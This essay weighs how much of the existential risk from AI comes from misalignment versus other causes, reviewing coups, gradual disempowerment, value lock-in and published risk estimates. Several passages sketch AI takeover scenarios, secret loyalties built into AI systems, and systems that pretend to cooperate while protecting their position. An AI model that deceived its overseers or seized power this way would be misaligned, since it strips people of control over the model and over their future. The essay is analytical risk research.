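The main reply is that people would use AI for defence too. Governments could screen orders for dangerous DNA, control laboratory equipment and look for people planning attacks. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can keep up if AI greatly speeds up invention, because some simple weapons have no simple defence.

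Much of the risk that remains when AI is aligned depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. He suspects there is one. An acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### War over who gets ahead

Aligned AI could also lead to war by making one country much stronger than its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen between the United States and China. One country's AI might learn to find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that no missile could get through. The other country would then have no way to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If it saw this coming, it might strike first.

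Fear of a rival's AI could start a war even if the fear were mistaken. Governments can't measure how good a rival's AI is as easily as they can count missiles and planes, so both sides might expect to win. They would also have less time to think, because AI speeds up fighting. A country that was falling behind might let a computer decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in this direction.

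Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over data centres that seem harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

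The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives one side a lasting lead. These are good reasons to think that a first strike would be a mistake, but a frightened government that doesn't believe them might still start a war. AI can help monitor arms agreements, and it might also let governments make binding promises.

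Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so war is most likely to be existential if the countries fight with weapons worse than today's. The race could also end without a war, if one country got so far ahead that the others had to obey it. Whether that was a permanent catastrophe would depend on who controlled the winning country.

### Seizing power without followers

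A ruler whose AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. This could happen even in an established democracy.

There are three main ways in which AI could help a small group to take over:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could insist that military AI put their orders first, even if the law said otherwise.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into each new generation, including the systems that armies and governments later buy.
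- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, invent weapons or hack into an army's robots.

A group might not need to control the whole army to seize power. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening. After a coup, strikes and protests would achieve little if AI could replace the strikers.

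The hardest step is turning a national coup into permanent rule over the world. If several countries had similar AI, a dictator in one of them would still have rivals, and could eventually lose a war. A coup in the country with the best AI would be more dangerous, because the new ruler might extend that country's lead and then conquer or intimidate everyone else.

The main reply is that nearly everybody has a reason to prevent an AI-assisted coup. Powerful people don't know which of them would win, so most of them would be safer if nobody could try. Governments and companies could agree to use only AI that obeys the law, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and make sure no single person controls the best systems. These measures would have to be in place before AI was good enough to help with a coup. Even then, a leader might gradually dismantle them, or claim to be preventing a coup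 while putting allies in charge of the AI companies.

People also disagree about how bad the resulting dictatorship would be. Some think a human dictator would be much less bad than a misaligned AI, since even a selfish ruler would probably keep some things that people value. If a dictatorship destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, it would be a terrible loss but not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. But a ruler who cared nothing for other people could destroy nearly all of it. Estimating this risk therefore requires judging what kind of person would take power, as well as how likely a coup is.

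### When nobody needs people

Most people could also lose their power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, both have less reason to keep people happy.

This could happen gradually. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, and people lose their wages. The government then gets most of its money from AI companies, so it listens to them more than to voters. Something similar happens in rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may persuade them to accept these changes. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep their influence in the others. Eventually,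 humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages could disappear but points out that somebody would still own the AI. If AI systems couldn't own property, all the income they produced would go to human owners. If they were allowed to own it, governments could tax their income and give the money to people. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection when he interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

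*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether this process could disempower the people at the top. The leaders of the main AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China number perhaps a few dozen. If alignment were solved, they could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where events were heading, so it would be strange if they competed so fiercely that they all lost control anyway. The reply guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

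This is a good argument that some people would keep their power, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else. If a few dozen owners controlled the world forever, the outcome could be as bad as a successful coup. Duvenaud thinks having your own perfectly aligned AI wouldn't protect you, because competition would still push everyone into a race to the bottom. Most AI systems will work for companies and states, whose interests may differ from those of the people in them. If someone asked such a system how to avoid losing power, it might answer that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't help with anything that would destabilise the government.

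*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this worry by treating people and AI as two sides in a bargain. People do well as long as the AI either needs them or would lose too much by fighting them. Once neither is true, economic growth doesn't protect them, because the AI can outbid them for land, energy and materials. The argument assumes that the AI doesn't care about people, so it doesn't apply directly to an aligned system. But it would apply in much the same way to an owner of aligned AI who didn't care about the public. A law could protect the weaker side if it still bound the stronger side after the weaker one had lost its leverage, but it is hard to say who would enforce it.

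People can hand decisions to AI without losing control, just as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Control depends on whether people could still change course if they disliked the results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

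Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms ends in collapse. She imagines that by 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda make public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Democracies spy on their citizens almost as much as dictatorships do. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the economy might run smoothly without people.

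The hardest thing to explain in both scenarios is why people would let them go on for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people who lost their jobs or their privacy would organise, and governments might respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to study it, and that they would all have a strong reason to act if they were all losing power. Jedlička is not entirely reassured, because he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a major social conflict before it arrives.

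Resistance to gradual disempowerment works best if it comes early. A general strike can force a government to negotiate while the economy still needs workers, but not after AI has replaced them. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most dangerous if people remain comfortable until they have lost their leverage. They have a better chance of stopping it if the harm is obvious from the start, as in much of Kasirzadeh's scenario.

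### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People could share power fairly, live in comfort and still ruin the future by committing to the wrong values. Grey and Segerie call this value lock-in, where today's moral and political views become fixed before people have time to improve them. Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. If one of them had used obedient AI to enforce its laws forever, slavery might never have ended.

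A modern equivalent might involve artificial minds. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which trillions of them do computing work under terrible conditions. If these minds could suffer, the result might be worse than all the suffering in history so far. The people in charge might not believe that the minds felt anything, or might prefer not to find out. Their AI could be perfectly aligned with them and still build such a system at their request.

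A hasty agreement could have a similar effect. Suppose two superpowers, both afraid of war, divided the rest of the solar system between them and had their AI systems enforce the treaty permanently. Such binding promises could help prevent a war, but they would also make it impossible to correct a bad bargain.

Making a set of values permanent is the hardest step here too. None has lasted forever so far, partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. AI could change that, since people can copy a system exactly and tell each copy to protect the same rules. But somebody would have to decide to make the rules permanent, and everyone else would have to fail to stop them.

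The usual reply is that people should keep their options open and use AI to help them think. An AI that follows instructions is safer in this respect than one trained to pursue a fixed moral theory, because its operators can change their minds. It could also point out arguments they had missed, but this would help only those who wanted to hear them. If someone asked an aligned AI never to question their religion or politics, it would comply.

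Forecasts are of little use in judging the risk of a moral catastrophe, because forecasters would first have to agree on what counts as one. Someone who thinks artificial minds can't suffer, for example, would see nothing wrong with a future that others consider the worst possible.

### The next generation of AI

Aligning today's AI systems doesn't guarantee that later ones will be aligned. A company's aligned AI might offer to build a much more capable successor, but warn that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The company's managers may accept if a rival is about to overtake them. If the company took that risk with five successive generations, the chance that all five were aligned would be only 59%.

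Somebody could also build a misaligned system without help from aligned AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that aligned systems might not stay aligned if they had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They also worry that early success would make people complacent. Nuclear deterrence, for example, has worked so far, and many governments now behave as if it always will.

A new misaligned AI would have to defeat the aligned systems people already had, which would probably be more numerous and have more computing power. Defeating them may be the hardest step. It would be easier if the new AI were much more capable than they were, or if people had already put it in charge of something important.

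AI may also get better at alignment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes millions of superintelligent systems working on the problem for years, at more than 100 times the speed of human thought. If they were aligned well enough to do the work honestly, each generation could make the next one safer. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved with each generation, the total risk over all future generations would be about 19%. If the chance stayed at 10% per generation, the total risk would reach 88% after 20 generations.

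Better research would improve the managers' odds, but it wouldn't remove their reason to hurry.

A catastrophe of this kind is still a misalignment catastrophe, even if earlier systems were aligned, so it belongs in *m* and not in the residual risk, unless the question is only about aligning the *first* advanced systems.

### Could alignment work make things worse?

Nielsen thinks the debate about AI concentrates too much on whether machines will escape human control. For him, the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether that was a person or a machine. His argument goes roughly as follows:

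1. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.
2. Superintelligence would produce far more of this understanding, far more quickly. If a recipe for ruin exists, somebody would probably find it sooner.
3. Aligning one system wouldn't stop other people from building systems with fewer restrictions, and they could borrow many of the same techniques.
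4. Alignment makes AI more useful and more pleasant, so companies sell more of it and attract more investment. Dangerous abilities therefore arrive sooner, before society has prepared for them.

Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Christiano and others developed it as part of their work on alignment. It made ChatGPT much less offensive than earlier chatbots and helped make it one of the most successful consumer products in history. That success helped start a race between AI companies.

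Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms should probably strengthen them, but one who only lifted weights would become a worse swimmer. Nielsen doesn't want people to build misaligned AI, but he thinks companies will pay for alignment anyway because it improves their products. Someone choosing what to work on should therefore usually choose safety work that the market won't supply, such as better laws and institutions or defences against new weapons. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, although he desperately hopes that he is wrong.

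The ChatGPT example is good evidence that alignment work can speed up the AI business, but weaker evidence that it raises the total risk. That depends on whether the increase in residual risk outweighs the reduction in misalignment risk. Suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive, and that without further alignment work there is a 10% risk from misalignment and a 5% residual risk. If the work halved the misalignment risk but doubled the residual risk, the total would stay at 14.5%. On these numbers, Nielsen is right only if alignment work more than doubles the residual risk. That would take a lot of acceleration, though it is possible if people would otherwise have used the extra years well.

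Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, is that if one superintelligent system is going to dominate the world, its goals will determine almost everything, so alignment matters most. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies already spend plenty of money on it. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely, while bringing superintelligence closer.

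The best answer to Nielsen is that people can use the same power to protect themselves. AI that can design a virus can also help design vaccines and detectors, and AI that can break into computers can find security flaws for the owners to fix. Far more people want to prevent a disaster than to cause one, and they will usually have more money and computing power. Defenders also need aligned AI for this, because they can't safely let a system design a vaccine or guard a power grid without knowing what it is trying to do. Some alignment work is therefore part of the defence that Nielsen wants.

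Fire protection gives some idea of what a successful defence might look like. Anyone can start a fire for free, and a single fire can kill many people and do billions of dollars of damage. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost about $55 billion to fires. Cities rarely burn down now, but people took thousands of years to develop these defences. Nielsen worries that AI could make something much more destructive than fire just as easy to start, and leave people only a few years to respond.

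Nielsen agrees that defensive work is valuable and supports developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The disagreement is partly about timing. If defenders get the best AI first and use it promptly, more capable AI could make the world safer. If attackers get similar systems soon afterwards, while governments are still debating DNA screening, his fears look much more reasonable.

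### What people in the field want to work on

Some people who work on existential risk now think the dangers from aligned AI deserve much more attention. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people going to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

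These figures cover every cause, including misalignment, so they don't measure the risk that would remain if AI were aligned. Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if there were no humans like us.

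The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems. For AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, 43 of the 59 (73%) answered "more" or "much more". For takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer was slightly towards "fewer". That result came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards "more". In memos for the meeting, many attendees argued that concentrated power and other risks from aligned AI could be as important as misalignment.

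One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular set of views, and guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of that group had also recommended more work on human takeover in widely read memos, some of which the organisers had put on a reading list. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic listed five groups with different views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups had been decently represented.

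Respondents may also have understood the question about resources differently. Some may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more money for one problem meant less for another. Others seem to have asked for more of nearly everything. Under either reading, respondents were judging where additional money or people should go, so their answers don't measure how large they thought each risk was.

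## How estimates divide AI risk between misalignment and other causes

Two breakdowns from 2023 separate misalignment, or something close to it, from the other ways AI could ruin the future. Both put it just below half of the total, so a single judgement about what counts as misalignment, or about which disasters are permanent, can decide whether it makes up more than half.

### Paul Christiano's numbers

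In 2023, Christiano published his guesses about the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Takeover by AI that people build | 15% |
| Takeover by AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Other irreversible failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
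| Any of these | 46% |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points of catastrophe risk, or 48%. The other 24 points come from the 78% of cases without a takeover, so the risk of catastrophe in those cases is 31%. Misalignment would account for most of the total only if that risk were below 28%.

This gap is too small to rely on, because Christiano said his percentages had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. In a separate comment, he put the risk from misalignment this century at maybe 20% and the total existential risk from AI at about 40%, which makes misalignment's share about half.

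The 9% may also be too high for this purpose. It is his probability that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, and he treated most people dying as nearly the same as extinction, which he later admitted was imprecise. If survivors rebuilt in cases that make up more than two of those nine percentage points, takeover would account for most of the remaining risk.

Takeover accounts for most of the risk in Christiano's estimates if we count deaths instead of lost futures. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, and attributed 11 of those 20 percentage points, or 55%, to takeover. The difference comes mainly from the last entry in the table, because people could drive themselves crazy or commit to a terrible political system without many of them dying.

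If the question covers only the *first* powerful systems, the 7% for takeover by later systems doesn't count toward misalignment's share, which falls to 15 out of 46, or 33%, and the residual risk rises to 36%. I think all 22 points should count toward the claim that misalignment accounts for most of the risk, because a solution that works only for the first generation doesn't solve alignment.

Christiano's figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. Without that effort, he would raise his 15% probability of takeover by systems that people build to about 50%. If the other outcomes kept their proportions in the remaining futures, takeover would then make up 79% of the total. Misalignment's share is below half partly because he expects people to work on it, so a funder who stopped paying for that work because of the 48% figure might raise the share.

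Another AI researcher replied with different estimates of about 24% for takeover and 7% for existential misuse, which makes takeover 77% of the combined risk. The researcher mostly agreed with Christiano about takeover, but thought the world was robust and that derailing it would take active effort. The researcher also set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of these categories. If half of that 33% were catastrophes with other causes, takeover's share would fall to about half.

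### A model built for a contest

The other breakdown comes from an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*. Its writers wanted to persuade the funder to pay more attention to dangers from AI that people still control. They built their estimate in five steps:

1. They took two Metaculus forecasts from May 2023: a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be to blame if one occurred. These multiply to 17%. Dividing by a 65% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 gives a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if it arrives by then.
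2. They sorted these catastrophes into 16 scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether competition is intense or mild, whether AI improves quickly or slowly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether AI is aligned. For example, intense competition (60%), slow improvement (50%), several systems (70%) and misalignment (65%) multiply to about 14% of all AI catastrophes.
3. In each scenario, they guessed how many of the catastrophes come from loss of control. The guesses range from 1% to 70% and average 35% after weighting by the probability of each scenario.
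4. They guessed how often each kind of catastrophe is permanent. Their figures go up to 80% for loss of control, and run from 20% to 55% for other causes.
5. They added up the scenarios and multiplied by the 26% from the first step.

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Permanent AI catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |

Loss of control therefore causes 49% of the permanent catastrophes in this estimate. It causes only about half as many catastrophes as everything else combined, but those catastrophes are nearly twice as likely to be permanent (about 63% compared with 35%).

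The first step has no effect on the split, because it multiplies both columns by the same number. With the more recent Metaculus forecasts of 35% and 25%, both kinds of permanent catastrophe would come out at about 3%. The weights in the tree of scenarios have only a small effect. If all 16 scenarios had equal weight, loss of control would cause 29% of catastrophes instead of 35%. The result depends almost entirely on the guesses in steps 3 and 4, for which there is no data.

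Small changes to those guesses move the share past half:

| Change to the model | Loss of control's share of permanent catastrophes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Loss of control causes 40% of catastrophes, not 35% | 54% |
| 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes are permanent | 59% |
| 20% of other catastrophes are permanent | 63% |
| 55% of other catastrophes are permanent | 38% |

I suspect the 35% for other causes is too high, at least for wars and pandemics. If only 8% of these catastrophes were permanent, in line with the Metaculus forecast for biological catastrophes that kill at least 95% of people, loss of control would account for 81% of the total. According to the entry, losing 95% of the population would be enough for civilisation to collapse, because survivors couldn't reach the remaining fossil fuels. But 5% of humanity is 400 million people, and the entry's definition of an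 unrecoverable collapse requires that no viable group survives anywhere.

On the other hand, the model probably leaves out some catastrophes with causes other than misalignment. Its list includes permanent totalitarian rule and the locking-in of bad values, but the first step counts only disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity. A bloodless dictatorship therefore adds nothing to the total. Neither does a bloodless AI takeover, so it is hard to say whether these omissions raise or lower misalignment's share.

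Loss of control also isn't the same as misalignment in this model. AI is misaligned in 64% of the catastrophes but out of control in only 35%, so in at least 29% someone controls the misaligned system. Misalignment might have contributed to some of these disasters and been irrelevant to others, and the model doesn't estimate how many. The loss-of-control category also includes accidental military escalation by automated systems, which might be a mistake by an aligned system.

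A commenter objected that early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production would work against AI-designed viruses as well as natural ones, and that the model left out cyberattacks. The writers disagreed about viruses, but admitted that they hadn't considered cyberattacks and should have talked to more researchers. They also warned that they had used single numbers rather than ranges throughout, so the model doesn't measure how uncertain its result is. The gap of 0.3 percentage points between its two columns of guesses therefore means very little.

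### Asking language models and asking experts

Two studies from 2026 seem to give much clearer answers, but they point in opposite directions.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. At the models' default settings, 88% of answers were "rogue AI", meaning the difficulty of controlling agents much more intelligent than people. Another 10% were competition between developers or countries, 1% were failures inside organisations, and almost none were malicious use.

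That 88% is a share of answers, not of the risk. If every model assigned 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other causes, all of the answers would name rogue AI, even though it accounted for less than half of the risk. The options also overlap. The competition option includes developers deploying unsafe AI because they fear losing a race, and if that AI then seizes power, misalignment is at least as much to blame as the race.

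The models' agreement isn't strong evidence either. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. As Kauk concludes, they are probably repeating an average of what people have published, shaped by their developers' training choices. A lot of that writing is about rogue AI, so the models would tend to name it whether or not it was the largest risk.

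More expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. But newer models didn't, and letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. These results don't show that better models have identified something about the risk that people have missed.

The second study is the MIT survey of 272 experts, in which misalignment was one of 24 risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate the risks they knew about in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning in between. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top five by average severity, if nobody takes new measures against AI risks, were:

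| Risk | Chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but it isn't among the top five risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, they expected that chance to fall to 9%, compared with 11% for power centralisation and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

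We can't infer misalignment's share of existential risk from these figures, mainly because the threshold for a catastrophic outcome is so low. An outcome could qualify by killing over a million people, about one in 8,000, or by costing over $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone. The top level includes both a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity, so an expert who expected only the smaller disaster would give the same answer as one who expected extinction.

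The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so part of that 21.5% may be misalignment risk. Competitive dynamics is more a reason other risks might occur than a separate kind of disaster. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those chances add up to at least 180%, so they can't be shares of one total.

The five-year limit probably lowers misalignment's ranking too, since the worst scenarios need AI more capable than today's. Saeri and colleagues found some of the widest disagreement among experts on risks without historical precedents, including misalignment. Some experts thought it implausible with current kinds of AI, while others thought it unlikely but rapidly catastrophic if it happened. If the second group is right, misalignment could be an ordinary risk for disasters that kill a million people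 but the largest risk for extinction. AI's share of all risk similarly rises with the death toll.

### Five meanings of "unaligned AI"

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, by Michael Aird, lists five things that Ord's 10% for "unaligned AI" might cover:

1. Systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
2. Systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes.
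3. Systems that successfully serve their operators at the expense of humanity.
4. Systems that act on the values people think they have, but not the ones they really have or would have after careful thought.
5. Systems with no goals of their own that make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by making a nuclear first strike more tempting.

Only the first is misalignment in Christiano's sense. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four might contribute a lot to existential risk, and that none of them seemed more important than the other three combined. If so, misalignment causes at most half of the risk from AI, and its share of all existential risk depends on what Ord was counting:

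| What Ord's 10% covers | Misalignment | Misalignment's share of all existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five kinds | At most 5% | At most 26% |
| Misalignment, with the other kinds negligible | 10% | 53% |
| Misalignment, with the other kinds at least as large but missing from his table | 10% | At most 34% |

The second row contradicts Aird's own view, but people assume it when they use Ord's table as evidence that misalignment accounts for most existential risk. Ord's chapter gives them some support, because it concentrates on an AI system seizing control, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. It also mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" and deliberate misuse as other threats, without saying whether the 10% includes them. The last row may count some futures twice, because Ord's "other" group already includes dystopias, some of which might depend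 on AI.

A broader definition can also make misalignment's share much larger. If aligned AI had to serve humanity's real interests, a dictator's obedient AI would be misaligned, and so might the systems involved in most of Christiano's other irreversible failures. Adding his 15% for those failures to his 22% for takeover gives misalignment 37 of the 46 points, or 80%. But solving alignment would then mean solving a large part of politics and moral philosophy as well as a technical problem. Using the 80% to argue for technical research therefore switches from the broad definition to a narrower one.

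### Where gradual loss of influence belongs

Gradual disempowerment, where people slowly lose their influence because nobody needs them, is the hardest case to classify. According to Wiblin's account of his interview with Duvenaud, people could lose control this way even if every AI system does exactly what it is told. Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with the abrupt takeovers that dominate discussions of AI safety.

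The different estimates would put this outcome in different places:

| Estimate | Where gradual loss of influence would go |
| --- | --- |
| Ord | One of the "other threats", which his 10% may or may not include |
| Christiano | Takeover if AI systems that don't care about people end up governing, and otherwise another irreversible failure |
| Contest model | Loss of control if misaligned systems run the economy, and other causes if competition erodes people's values |
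| Kauk | Competition, which explicitly includes ceding control to AI |
| Saeri and colleagues | Mostly loss of human agency, a separate risk from misalignment |

Changing where we draw the line between misalignment and other causes can change misalignment's share of the risk. If five of Christiano's 22 percentage points for takeover came from gradual handovers to obedient systems, and we didn't count those as misalignment, its share would fall from 48% to 37%. If instead five of his 15 points for other failures involved systems quietly pursuing their own goals, its share would rise to 59%.

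A reasonable test is whether people would still have lost their influence if every AI system had done what its operator intended. If so, better alignment wouldn't have prevented the loss, and the loss belongs with the other harms involving AI. By this test, the scenario in Duvenaud's interview isn't misalignment, even though AI systems may run nearly everything by the end.

The test gets harder to apply when people try to reverse the process. Suppose a country tries, after 30 years, to take decisions back from its AI systems. If the systems pretend to cooperate while protecting their position, misalignment made the loss permanent. If they would obey but the companies that own them refuse to give the order, misalignment played no part. A forecaster would have to imagine that future dispute in some detail to know whether to attribute the catastrophe to misalignment, and probably few have done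 so.

### Does every takeover count in full?

So far, we have counted every existential catastrophe equally. But some would destroy more of the future's value than others, so we could also ask what share of the expected *loss* comes from misalignment.

Christiano counts his entire 22% probability of AI takeover toward the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, although he says a takeover need not kill anyone and "may not even be an objectively terrible future". The main argument for counting every takeover in full is that humanity would lose nearly everything it might have achieved, even if the AI systems left people a comfortable place to live. The argument against is that the systems might care about some of the same things as people or, as Greaves pointed out, might have lives that go well. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would also consider a takeover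 that kills them far worse than one that doesn't.

The other catastrophes need weights too. The table applies some invented ones to Christiano's probabilities, assuming that extinction from other causes loses everything:

| Value lost in a takeover | Value lost in other irreversible failures | Takeover's share of expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 95% | 50% | 56% |
| 60% | 90% | 37% |

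Takeover has a majority share in the second row because a bad political system there loses only half of the future's value. Its share is little more than a third when AI systems do better with the future than bad human rulers would. So it matters whether a takeover by people would be better or worse than one by AI, but many labels cover both. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, for instance, Bales counts a group of people using AI to seize power as an example of AI disempowering humanity.

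Tom Davidson compares the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He first argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. So he expects a typical AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person.

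But a typical system wouldn't seize power. If one did, its training must have failed in some important way, and might also have failed to give it good values. Davidson thinks this should make us more worried about AI takeover, though only moderately. A system that wanted good things for the world might still seize power because it lacked respect for the law and for people's freedom.

The same reasoning applies to people. Those who try to rule the world are probably more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, and some are vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. A human ruler might also make stupid, irreversible mistakes, although listening to good AI advice could prevent many of them. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

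He also gives the best reason to doubt this, which is that companies may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, and much less on being kind. The goals of such systems might be to make steady progress, use resources efficiently and finish on schedule. A world run by a system with those goals could contain almost nothing that people would value, even if the system weren't cruel.

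In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalled that several researchers had compared the two and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The reader also noted that many people had misread the title's "might be" as a claim that human takeover is worse on average.

I don't think the evidence supports a confident answer. Today's AI systems mostly behave well towards people, but they haven't had the chance to take over the world, so we can't learn much from them about systems that would. History has many examples of human rulers, but none had a superintelligent adviser or could expect to rule forever. It seems reasonable to give AI takeover and human takeover about the same weight, which leaves misalignment's share of the risk close to what the probabilities alone imply.

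### Futures that survive but disappoint

Measuring risk by how much of the future's value is lost could also shrink misalignment's share, by far more than any of the factors above. William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe and still lose most of the future's potential value.

In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) model the expected value of the future as roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. Surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover that leaves people alive in a nearly worthless future does not count as surviving.

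Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is then worth 10% of the best one we could feasibly reach. The expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as eliminating all existential risk.

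If misaligned AI causes every failure to survive in this example, it accounts for 100% of the existential risk but only 22% of the expected loss of value. Humanity expects to lose 92 percentage points of value, 20 to misalignment and 72 to flawed futures. Solving alignment would recover only two of those 92 points, because the rescued futures would be as flawed as the others. Misalignment would cause most of the loss only if surviving futures were worth, on average, more than 75% as much as the best future.

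So the argument depends almost entirely on the 10%. One way to defend a low number is to treat a future's value as the product of several factors, such as how well its people live, how they treat digital minds and what they do with the rest of the universe. A civilisation that scored 63% on each of five factors would have only 10% of the possible value, and the people living in it might not notice what was missing.

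Many people would reject that. They might say a peaceful world where everyone is free and happy is nearly as good as a future can get, even if it leaves most of the stars unused. If surviving futures are worth 90% of the best one, flawed futures account for only 8 points of the expected loss, and misalignment causes 71% of it. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about this, because it depends on what makes a future good.

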